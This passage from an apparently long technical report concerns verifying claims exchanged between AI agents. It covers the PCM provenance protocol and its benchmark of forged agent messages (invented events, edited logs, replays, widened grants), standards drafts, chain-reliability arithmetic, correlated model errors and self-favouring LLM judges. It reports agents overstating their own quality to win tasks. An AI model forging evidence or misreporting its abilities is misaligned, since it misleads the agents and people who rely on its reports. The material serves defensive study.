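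At every step, the signer and the receiver both check that S(child) ⊆ S(parent), where S(g) is the set of requests that a grant g allows. For a chain of grants from g₀ (Alice's) to gₙ, this gives S(gₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ S(g₀), so the last agent can't request anything that Alice didn't allow. Software can compare amounts and order numbers exactly, so small changes can't add up here as they do when agents reword a claim.

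The comparison follows a fixed table and is sometimes too strict. For example, "at least 81" and "at most 81" together allow only 81, but PCM doesn't accept them in place of "exactly 81". A more serious limitation is that Alice can't withdraw a grant before it expires.

### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages. A program generated them from real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals, so the truth of each statement was known. Of these messages, 712 were false in one of 16 ways, such as citing an invented event, editing a log record, replaying an old message or widening a grant.

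PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as accept-unproven and accepted 10. All 10 cited a real event that a later event had undone. Five cited a passing test run, but the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. The other five cited the first version of a file that the sender had since overwritten.

Of the 78 honest claims with proper evidence, 76 were proven. The other two concerned websites that returned "page not found". The agent had reached the host, but the executor recorded the call as unsuccessful, so PCM rejected both messages.

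Ghosh also modelled what six existing protocols let a receiver check:

| Receiver's checks | What they cover | False messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | The sender's description of itself | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 (98.6%) |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature, the time and repeated requests | 682 (95.8%) |
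| SCITT receipts | Whether a trusted log contains the cited records | 550 (77.2%) |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether someone authorised a purchase | 509 (71.5%) |
| AP2, a payments protocol | Whether someone authorised a purchase | 504 (70.8%) |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of the above for these three | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | The claims, their evidence and the sender's authority | 10 (1.4%) |

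SCITT receipts exposed many forged records, but adding more signatures helped little because SCITT has no rule that connects a record to a claim. A sender could cite a genuine record of one event as evidence for another.

With PCM, an honest message with one such claim had a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 KB, depending on the type of claim, or about 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof. A message with three claims took 11.7 KB, or roughly 3,000 tokens, but the evidence goes to the checking software and never has to enter a model's context window. The median checking time was 0.8 milliseconds with one verifier and 1.2 milliseconds with another. The sender waits about a second for the signer to publish a log root that covers its latest records.

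### How far to trust the result

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 false messages, 13 of which did not involve outdated evidence. Six of these passed off Alice's approval of something else, such as a $5 refund, as approval of the request. The other seven exploited an unusual way of writing a network address, which PCM read as one address and the computer as another. Ghosh then fixed both faults, added 47 messages and reran the test. The final score is therefore stronger evidence that PCM stops tricks he already knew about than that it stops new ones.

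The 1.4% also depends on the mix of false claims. PCM accepted all ten messages whose evidence was real but out of date because of a later event. If half of the false claims in a real system were of this kind, PCM would accept about half of the total unless the receiver added its own checks. The 1.4% also assumes that the receiver distinguishes the middle verdict, "accept-unproven", from "accept". Software that accepted messages with either verdict would let through 86 false ones, or 12%.

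The figures for the other protocols deserve even more caution, because Ghosh modeled those protocols from their specifications instead of running their software. AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal with purchases, but 450 of the 712 lies were about tests, hosts and files. AP2 did much better on lies about delegated authority, accepting only 21 of 90. Ghosh does seem to have modeled these two protocols generously. His best estimate is that a faithful version of AP2 would accept 553 false messages, not 504.

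He also reports that PCM missed two of the four targets he had set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. B can partly solve the problem of outdated evidence by refusing evidence whose oldest record is more than a few minutes old and by comparing a file's hash with that of its own copy. For a later version, Ghosh has designed messages that include every record from the cited call up to the moment of sending, so that B could see whether a test failed later. Each extra record would add about 1 KB.

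B still has to trust the signer, regardless of the benchmark results. A single key signs the messages, the grants and the log roots, so anyone who stole it could send requests as any agent and forge Alice's approval. Witnesses can expose a rewritten log, but they don't countersign messages or grants. B must also trust the executors to record each call under the right type of tool. Like any separate recorder, the signer gives B little protection if a dishonest company runs both the signer and A. Figuera's Sello avoids this problem but, unlike PCM, needs the called services to cooperate.

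### What PCM can prove about the 14.2 GWh

In the energy-use example, the search sub-agent could prove that its request reached the company's website and that it had saved a file with particular contents. These two proofs wouldn't show that the file is a copy of the page, because the sub-agent chose what to write in it. A later version of PCM could add a type of claim that does show this, since an executor that fetches a page also sees its text.

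No such addition would make "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025" provable, because that sentence describes the company and the log only records what the agent did. The sub-agent could include the sentence in the message's free text, which the signer signs but nobody checks. If the same message contained a proven claim that the sub-agent had reached the website, the verdict on the message would be "accept" even if the electricity figure was wrong. A developer who uses PCM for research agents has to make sure that the lead agent doesn't take this verdict as covering the free text.

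### What a sub-agent should return

Ghosh suggests that the receiving software check each message before the model sees it. The software would drop rejected messages and label every remaining claim as "proven" or as something "the sender says". He didn't test whether models take these labels into account.

For claims about the world, the lead agent also needs something it can compare with the claim. A sub-agent could return its findings as a list in which each entry has the following fields. The format is this report's own suggestion, and it combines ideas from several of the studies described so far:

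| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | E1: "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity at its owned sites in 2025." | The sub-agent writes the sentence, and the runtime assigns the identifier |
| Passage | "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025" | The sub-agent selects it, and the runtime confirms that it appears in the saved page |
| Records | Identifiers of the fetch and the saved page | The runtime |
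| Basis | Stated in the source | The sub-agent |
| Open doubts | "The page gives no figure for rented warehouses. No company-wide total found." | The sub-agent |

Each entry contains a single claim because one label for a paragraph of four claims could hide an error in one of them. The passage and the record identifiers serve the same purpose as in a log, but the lead agent receives them with the claim. The "basis" field records whether the claim comes from a statement in the source, the sub-agent's inference, or its training.

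The doubts matter because the sub-agent may be the only agent that knows what it looked for and didn't find. They are also the hardest part to check, because the sender chooses which records to disclose, so PCM can't prove that something didn't happen. A sub-agent that reports "no company-wide total found" should list its searches and the pages it opened. If both agents share a runtime, software can compare that list with the full log. The lead agent can then judge whether the search was thorough enough, or send another sub-agent to look.

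Once software has confirmed the records and the wording of the passage, the lead agent can have the claim checked for support in the passage, as a citation would be. If the sub-agent belongs to another company, the lead agent can't open its log, so the message has to include the saved text and the log records.

This format takes more tokens than a plain summary, but the increase is modest if the passages are short and the hashes and proofs stay outside the context window. A required field for doubts could also attract routine warnings that make the important one easy to miss, so it makes sense to ask only for doubts that would change how someone used the claim.

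### Standards and drafts

PCM is still one developer's proposal. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is more established. It is a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, in which an issuer signs a statement, for example that a piece of software passed a security scan. A transparency service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Anyone who trusts the service's key can then confirm offline that the statement is in the log.

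The service doesn't need to understand the statement, so an issuer could also register an agent's claim about electricity. But registration proves only that the issuer produced the statement, which may be false. Issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others, and two issuers can register contradictory ones. Birkholz and colleagues let the receiver decide which issuers to trust, and advise against accepting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service.

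This architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. It was still the working group's only published standard in late November, according to the group's document list, IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. A set of reference interfaces was with the editors for publication, and the IETF's steering group was due to discuss a format for one type of receipt on 17 December.

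The same list includes 39 related documents, 15 of them with "agent" in the title, on subjects such as agents' actions and the origin of the text in their prompts. The IETF doesn't mark any of the 39 as a working-group document, so they are proposals by individuals or companies. Such a draft is valid for at most six months, and its publication doesn't imply that the IETF agrees with it. Figuera noted in May that the working group had no draft on agents' tool calls, and judging by the titles, it still had none in November.

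Other drafts deal with who signs. IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), a September draft, calls for one signature from an agent's owner and another from a policy authority, and tells receivers to refuse the document if both signatures use the same key. A single company could presumably still create two keys, so a receiver also needs to know who controls each one.

*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026), a draft that expires on 6 January 2027, links the record of an agent's action to its authorisation and to a hash that fixes the state of the agent's memory at the time. It addresses cases where a log accurately shows that an agent made a payment it was allowed to make, but doesn't show that the agent did so because of a tool result its memory system had quarantined as untrustworthy. Rampalli warns that such a reference proves nothing until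 a verifier follows it and checks the contents, and that a dishonest runtime can also produce a tamper-evident record.

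## Judging the reliability of a whole chain

Even when a lead agent receives the 14.2 GWh figure with its source passage, its records and the sub-agent's doubts, it still has to decide how far to rely on the figure. Any step between the company's page and the finished profile can go wrong. A developer can measure how often each step fails, but then has to work out from those rates how reliable the whole chain is.

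### Combining the reliabilities of the links

Suppose a developer has tested the four links of the energy-use example separately. The web tool extracts a claim correctly 95% of the time, the search sub-agent reports it correctly 90% of the time, the lead agent keeps it intact in the brief 80% of the time, and the writing agent gets it right 99% of the time. If any one failure spoils the claim, the calculation for the records in the five-agent chains applies here too:

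| The links' failures | Calculation | Claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap as much as possible | The lowest of the four rates | 80% |
| Are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.99 | 68% |
| Never overlap | 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.01) | 64% |

The lead agent alone spoils 20% of the claims, so the chain's reliability is at most 0.80. Reporting this weakest-link figure as the chain's reliability assumes the best case, in which the other agents spoil only claims that the lead agent also spoils. The possible overestimate grows with the length of the chain. For ten links at 0.95 each, the chain's reliability is 0.95 in the best case, about 0.60 if the links fail independently, and 0.50 in the worst case, in which no two links fail on the same claim.

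Real chains probably fall between the extremes, because several agents are likely to mishandle a claim with an awkward qualifier. A developer can avoid guessing by measuring how often each link preserves the claims that earlier links left intact. The product of those rates is exact, whether or not the failures are independent. The upper bound no longer applies if a later agent can repair a mistake, for example by reopening the company's page.

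### Trust discounting

A single number can't show whether a claim is probably false or the agent just knows little about it. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang introduced in 2001, represents disbelief and uncertainty separately. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) describes an opinion as having four parts. Belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u) add up to 1, and the base rate (a) is the probability of the claim before any evidence.

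To use a sub-agent's opinion, the lead agent "discounts" it by its own trust in the sub-agent. If that trust is (b′, d′, u′), the lead agent's opinion of the claim becomes:

- belief: b′ × b
- disbelief: b′ × d
- uncertainty: d′ + u′ + b′ × u

Suppose the lead agent's trust in the sub-agent is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the sub-agent's opinion of the energy figure is (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The lead agent then has a belief of 0.72, a disbelief of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.24. Its distrust of the sub-agent adds to its uncertainty rather than its disbelief, because an unreliable agent's report is weak evidence for the figure, not evidence against it.

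Adding a × u to the belief gives a single probability. With a base rate of 0.5, that probability is 0.925 for the sub-agent and 0.84 for the lead agent. With a base rate of 0.1, the lead agent's probability falls to 0.74. The longer the chain, the more the probability depends on the base rate, which is often a guess.

The method also distinguishes functional trust (how well someone does a particular job) from referral trust (how well someone recommends others). According to *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a valid chain ends in functional trust, and every earlier step is referral trust. The lead agent needs referral trust in the sub-agent's choice of sources and functional trust in the company's metering. A sub-agent can deserve referral trust even if it measures nothing itself, and an agent that calculates very well may still be poor at picking websites.

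### Grading transmitters as hadith scholars did

Few developers have figures as exact as 0.80 for their agents. Raja therefore uses ranked grades, which he takes from the study of hadith. After Muhammad's death in 632, reports about him spread through ever longer chains of people, and some of these reports were mistaken or invented. Scholars required complete chains and kept biographical records of the transmitters, whom they judged on integrity and precision. A weak transmitter lowered the grade of the whole chain. Independent chains could raise a "good" report to "sound", and scholars could still reject a report for its content even if its chain looked perfect.

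This outline, for which Raja cites Jonathan Brown's *Hadith* (2017), agrees with other accounts of the traditional method. Modern historians are more doubtful about how well it worked, since people could forge a chain as easily as a report. Agents could forge chains too, which is a reason to take the chain from a log they can't write to.

In Raja's version, each source, tool or model is reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected. The grades are separate for each subject, because a model that is good with dates may be bad with equations, and a new model version starts without a grade. A tool that extracts or shortens text can only lose information, so its grade is a strict limit. A model that writes new text may also repair an earlier error, but the repair counts only if other evidence supports it. Separately, a program called a content critic compares the claim with what the system already holds.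 The two results together decide what happens to the claim:

| Chain | Content is consistent | Content contradicts other claims | Critic can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, all transmitters reliable | Use | Human review | Use with a caveat |
| Complete, some ungraded or middling | Use with a caveat | Hold for review | Hold for review |
| Incomplete, or with a weak transmitter | Hold until another chain supports it | Quarantine | Hold for review |
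| With a rejected transmitter | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the lead agent in the energy-use example had a record of dropping qualifiers, its grade would be weak, and so would the grade of the whole chain. With nothing to compare the figure against, the system would hold it for review, even if the search sub-agent had done its job well.

### The test on 20,000 textbook claims

Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. He simulated four transmitters (two text-extraction tools and two models) by adding errors to the claims, such as swapped digits or flipped signs, at set rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The software worked out grades from 30% of the claims, and Raja used the rest for the test.

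The software quarantined all 4,057 test claims whose chain contained a rejected transmitter, which confirms that it follows its rule. But most of those claims were probably undamaged. The rejected transmitter was the model with the 15% damage rate, and even if all its claims had also gone through the worse extraction tool, the chance of damage would have been 1 − 0.85 × 0.82, or 30%.

The software recovered three of the four grades from audits. The extraction tool with the 18% rate, the worst of the four, stayed ungraded. Raja explains that this tool appeared too rarely in the grading sample to provide enough evidence in any subject. That is puzzling, because he also writes that he assigned the tools to claims uniformly at random, which should have given it about half of the claims. Still, grading by subject does divide the evidence into small groups, so a bad transmitter with few checked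 claims goes unnoticed.

Two analyses were inconclusive. Raja wanted to compare his system's error rate with that of a system that selects claims by a model's confidence when both used the same share of claims. His system never used more than 4.8% of the claims in that comparison, so there was no shared percentage at which to compare the two. None of the claims it used were damaged, but a simulated reviewer who never made mistakes had settled the reviewed cases, which may partly explain this. The confidence scores were not useful either, because the software computed them from surface features of the text before the damage occurred.

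The main limitation was the content critic, which mostly compares words and returned no verdict on most real sentences. In a separate experiment, Raja made the system slower to downgrade transmitters. The share of claims the system used rose from 7.1% to 10.0%, but the number of grades it recovered fell from two to none. The test doesn't show whether grading transmitters produces better answers than a simpler method would.

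### How much agreement between chains is worth

Suppose three chains each deliver a wrong figure 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If all the errors come from one faulty page that the three chains share, they are all wrong in 10% of cases, and the second and third chains add no evidence that the figure is right.

Partial sharing is nearly as bad. If the shared page is wrong 5% of the time and each chain's own steps cause the remaining errors, all three chains are wrong about 5% of the time, which is fifty times as often as with independent chains. A mistake on the shared page is also harder to detect because it gives every chain the same wrong figure, while separate mistakes tend to produce figures that disagree.

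A provenance graph can reveal the shared page. Software runs a backward query from each version of the claim and looks for items that appear in more than one result:

| Where the agent found the figure | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|
| The company's page | The company's meters |
| A news article | The company's page, and so the same meters |
| An industry database | The company's bills, and so the same meters |

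Checking the database can reveal a typing error on the company's page, but checking the article can't. None of the three can reveal a faulty meter. Chains are therefore independent only with respect to particular errors, so it makes sense to ask which error an extra chain would catch before adding it.

The search can go back only as far as the records do. An agent's log ends at the article it read, so someone has to follow up the article's own sources to connect it to the company's page. If the article names no sources, the two chains look independent, and the only hint of a common origin may be an oddity they share, such as the same missing warehouses.

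Hadith scholars had the same problem with a "pivot", a transmitter through whom apparently separate chains all passed. Raja's software looks for pivots by comparing the transmitters, the model families and the original sources. It upgraded the claim in all 603 matched pairs from the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and all 104 from two textbooks, and correctly refused to upgrade in eight control cases. But the experiment didn't measure whether the upgraded claims were more often true. The Wikipedia pairs also may not be independent, because editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones.

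A pivot can also cause errors in subjective logic, which has a separate operation for fusing opinions. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* points out that discounting two opinions and then fusing them gives a different result from fusing them first. Suppose the sub-agent read two independent pages, each giving a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and the lead agent's trust in it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as before. Fusing the pages first and discounting once gives a belief of 0.76. Discounting each page and then fusing gives 0.84, which is higher than the lead agent's belief of 0.8 in the sub-agent, because the calculation counts one sub-agent as two independent sources. *PaTAS* (2025) notes that the right variant of fusion depends on whether the sources are correlated, which the developer has to know already.

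### Errors that different models share

Suppose two sub-agents use models from different companies and read different documents. Their chains have no common ancestor in the graph, yet both agents may read a figure for owned sites as a company-wide total because their models learned the same habit in training. The runtime doesn't record that cause, so the graph can list the models' names but can't show which mistakes they share.

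Researchers have to measure how often models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

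A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent voters. If n models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models that chose the better of two answers:

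| Group of models | Average correlation | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they shared most of their errors. If two chains are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 6% of cases (0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09), compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Using different companies' models hardly helped, since the frontier models' errors were about as correlated across companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

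Agreement among models is still evidence that an answer is right, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 72% of all items and on 91% of those where all nine models agreed. Independent models of the same quality would have been right on 99.99% of the unanimous items. The test took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but people often read these sentences differently, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible.

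Adding weaker models has mixed results. Hossain and colleagues combined five small-model judges with six frontier models and got the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges. The majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

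*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a better case for voting. It argues that agreement between models can check reasoning better than models trained to grade each step can. It also reports that voting can't expose a convention that all the models follow. In one example, all four models gave an energy value per mole when the expected answer was per gram.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between a model's repeated answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on hard science questions. In 77% of results, the model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and it was wrong in 48% of those cases.

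None of these tests involved agents extracting a figure from a web page, where models may share fewer errors. But using different models helps very little when they all read the same bad material. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested models from three companies by giving them only poisoned documents. Their agreement was 0.96, and they were wrong 99% of the time. For the energy figure, a second source such as the electricity bills would therefore be more useful than a second model reading the company's page.

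### Learning which agents to trust

An agent can also judge others by their record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) began by testing whether models do this without help. They trained small models to answer questions after seeing five earlier rounds and the current answers of two other agents, one always right and one always wrong. Then they swapped the two agents' roles. A model that relied on the record should have followed the agent that was now wrong, but accuracy mostly changed little, so the models were judging the current answers and largely ignoring the record. When both agents were wrong and explained their reasoning, accuracy fell from about 85% to between 20% and 49%.

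The team's remedy has two stages. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent's reliability. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the agents' answers. Because the model writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, a persuasive answer can't influence them.

In the hardest test, one agent always gave the right answer and three gave plausible wrong ones. When the agents gave answers without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on general knowledge questions rose from 84.4% to 97.8%. With four ordinary agents of differing ability, the gains were smaller, and the same model's accuracy on science questions fell from 92.5% to 85.0%. The tests used only 90 general knowledge questions and 40 science questions, so a rise from 90% to 100% on the science questions means four more correct answers. Every test included at least one strong agent for the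 model to find.

Learned trust creates a new risk, because an agent with a good record can become unreliable after a model update or an attack. When Zhou and colleagues made the historically reliable agent give a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy dropped by more than 40%. A developer should therefore keep checking samples of a trusted agent's claims.

### Agents that overstate their own quality

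Where no record exists, a lead agent may have to rely on what other agents say about themselves. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) describes a simulation in which a program assigned tasks to ten agents, three of which exaggerated their quality. Choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random, because the exaggerators won every task. Choosing by the true scores, which perfect outside testing would reveal, gave 0.95.

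Choosing agents by their self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 variations, mainly those with many dishonest agents and large exaggerations. In a small trial with Claude models, choosing by self-reported quality also did worse than random choice, scoring 8.90 out of 10 compared with 9.30. The agent that claimed the highest quality in that trial could answer in only one or two sentences. Choosing by verified quality also scored 9.30, so this trial of ten tasks showed no benefit from using verified quality over choosing at random.

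Prakash proposes labelling each quality score by its origin: the agent itself, the runtime's observations, a named third party or an external benchmark. A2A's Agent Cards could include these labels.

The runtime's own observations are the easiest to obtain, but it takes many of them to show much about reliability. If a sub-agent has copied 20 out of 20 checked figures correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without a mistake, and the count restarts with each new model version.

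## When the source is a model's own output

Suppose the lead agent in the energy-use example needs to check whether 14.2 GWh is the total for the whole company. It calls a tool named "energy_expert" and gets back "Yes, 14.2 GWh is the company's total consumption." The tool runs a second language model, which answered without opening any page. The runtime adds the answer to the lead agent's context as a tool result, in the same form as a database row or a meter reading. The lead agent then writes in its brief that an expert tool confirmed the total. A signed receipt wouldn't expose the problem, because the call happened and returned that sentence.

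### Semantic laundering and the three classes of tool

Romanchuk and Bondar call this "semantic laundering". They use "warrant" to mean the link between a claim and the observations that justify it. A step can increase warrant only by adding a new observation or a new, independently validated rule of inference, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Laundering happens when a claim with weak warrant passes through a trusted interface and comes out with strong warrant without such a step. The claim may still be true, so laundering is different from hallucination.

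Their remedy is to classify tools by what their results can show:

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Can its result count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reports the state of the outside world | A database query or a sensor | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting or filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | A call to a language model | No |

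A program that adds up the company's electricity bills is a computation tool, and "energy_expert" is a generator. Some tools are harder to classify. A model that reads the number off a photograph of a meter generates text, but it also reports the state of the meter. If a search tool returns real pages with a model-written summary, the runtime has to label the two parts separately.

### The argument that circular justification is unavoidable

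Romanchuk and Bondar make three assumptions about typical agent software:

1. It treats the outputs of agents and tools as interchangeable statements of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides whether the agent may assert a claim outright, and statements written by models can influence this decision.

If an agent makes a claim and sends it to a second model through a tool, the second model's answer counts as an observation under the second assumption. Under the third, that answer helps decide the status of the original claim. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the justification is circular, because one model-written statement has helped to justify another. A stronger second model wouldn't help, because its answer would still be a statement, not an observation. They derive this from the assumptions, without experiments,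 and limit it to software that meets all three. Labelling generators and keeping their results out of the observations removes the circularity.

The argument is right that software will overrate a model's opinion if it can't tell the opinion from a meter reading. But the three assumptions aren't enough to show that the justification is circular, meaning that a claim ends up supporting itself. A second witness to an accident can support the first, as long as the second isn't just repeating what they heard. Romanchuk and Bondar reach the conclusion of circularity by describing both models' statements as products of "the same epistemic process". That description is fair if the second model repeats whatever it receives, but it isn't true of every pair of models. The argument also gives the second model's reliability no weight as evidence.

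### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Suppose 70% of an agent's claims are true and a second model reviews them. In tests on claims with known answers, this reviewer approved 95% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. For 1,000 claims, its verdicts would be:

| Verdict | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 665 | 120 | 85% |
| Rejected | 35 | 180 | 16% |
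| All claims | 700 | 300 | 70% |

The reviewer checked no outside source, but its approval still raises the probability that a claim is true from 70% to about 85%, because it approves true claims more often than false ones. If it approved 95% of both, then out of 1,000 claims it would pass 665 true ones and 285 false ones. The approved claims would still be 70% true, so approval would add no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the extreme case, a judge that approves every answer and so reports a perfect score however inaccurate the answers are. The label "reviewed" doesn't distinguish these cases, so the receiving agent also needs the reviewer's measured error rates.

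Romanchuk and Bondar hold that a claim's status depends only on its connection to observations and admissible inferences, not on the quality of the component that generated it. In their words, "Even an ideal LLM remains a GENERATOR". So they would probably reply that the reviewer looked at the same claim and added no observation about electricity. They could add that an auditor who asked what the energy figure is based on would learn about the reviewer's past performance but nothing about the company.

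This reply is convincing about chains of sources, since an approval can't replace the meter or the bill at the end of a chain. But the approval still has some value. The tests that produced the 95% and the 40% are observations, and Bayes' rule, which turns them into the 85%, is a mathematical derivation of the kind that Romanchuk and Bondar accept. People similarly trust a thermometer because someone has checked its readings against known temperatures.

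Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code rates every generator's output as "weak". A better rule would keep the generator label and attach the error rates. Those rates have to be measured on similar claims, ideally ones written by the same model, because a reviewer may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

### How models judge their own and related models' work

Many real reviewers are more lenient than the invented one. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge approved 96% of valid claims and rejected 25% of invalid ones, its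 approval would raise the probability that a claim is true from 70% to only about 75%. A rejection would lower it to about 27%, but the judge would reject only about one claim in ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, and approved 83.8% of the valid feedback, the least of any. Its approval would raise the probability that a claim is correct from 70% to 81%, and it is the most useful reviewer in this case despite rejecting more valid feedback than the other judges. Combining judges caught less of the invalid feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro did alone. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2%, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%. The study covers a single task, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested.

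How much a check helps also depends on which model wrote the claim. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the invented example, the gain is 85 − 70 = 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and generally largest when it checked those of another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. When one model checked another, it accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the other model's.

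Part of the explanation may be that strong models already check themselves while answering, so a second check has less to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models. Gains from checking were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. A reviewer can only compare the energy figure with what it learned in training unless it has the company's page in its context to check against.

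Recent models still prefer their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names reduced the preference only slightly. Good writing can't explain this result, because all the models ranked the same answers. But the measure compares the models' rankings only with one another, so it doesn't show which ranking was right.

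Models can also favour answers from other models in their family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four older open model families, with no model judging its own answers. A family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in that family than from the other judges. Qwen and Yi showed equal bias when Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers.

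Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for text from its own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable per token to the judge as other text, and adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Answer order was a bigger problem than family, because the judge chose a different winner in 55% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Not every model judge favors its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher on its own family than the other judges were, while Gemma and Llama judges were slightly more lenient on theirs. So a developer has to measure each reviewer's bias. Asking one reviewer repeatedly doesn't replace that measurement, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

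### Claims recalled from training

A model can also be the source of a claim without any tool call. If the lead agent adds "about average for the sector" from its training, the log contains the prompt and the remark but no document to check. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced the term "fact tracing" for finding the training examples behind such a statement. The two main approaches researchers have since tried are looking for matching text and estimating each example's influence on the model.

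*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for the first approach. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. The tool finds every stretch of an answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows up to ten documents for each. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in an average of 4.46 seconds because the team sorted the text in advance. The search runs on ordinary processors but needs 40 terabytes of fast storage.

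For a claim such as the year the Space Needle opened, a user can open the matching document, check its origin and decide whether to believe it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer or as evidence for it. For example, the words "used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025" could match a page about a different company. Exact matching also misses rewritten text. In tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that once variables were renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens.

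### Estimating the influence of training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if developers retrained the model without a particular example. Retraining once for every example is impossible at this scale, so the method calculates a score from the finished model:

influence(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the claim. The gradients g(z) and g(q) describe how small changes to the model's parameters would change its error on each. H describes how the total training error curves around the final parameters. It is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical version approximates it. A high score means, roughly, that learning from z also made q more likely.

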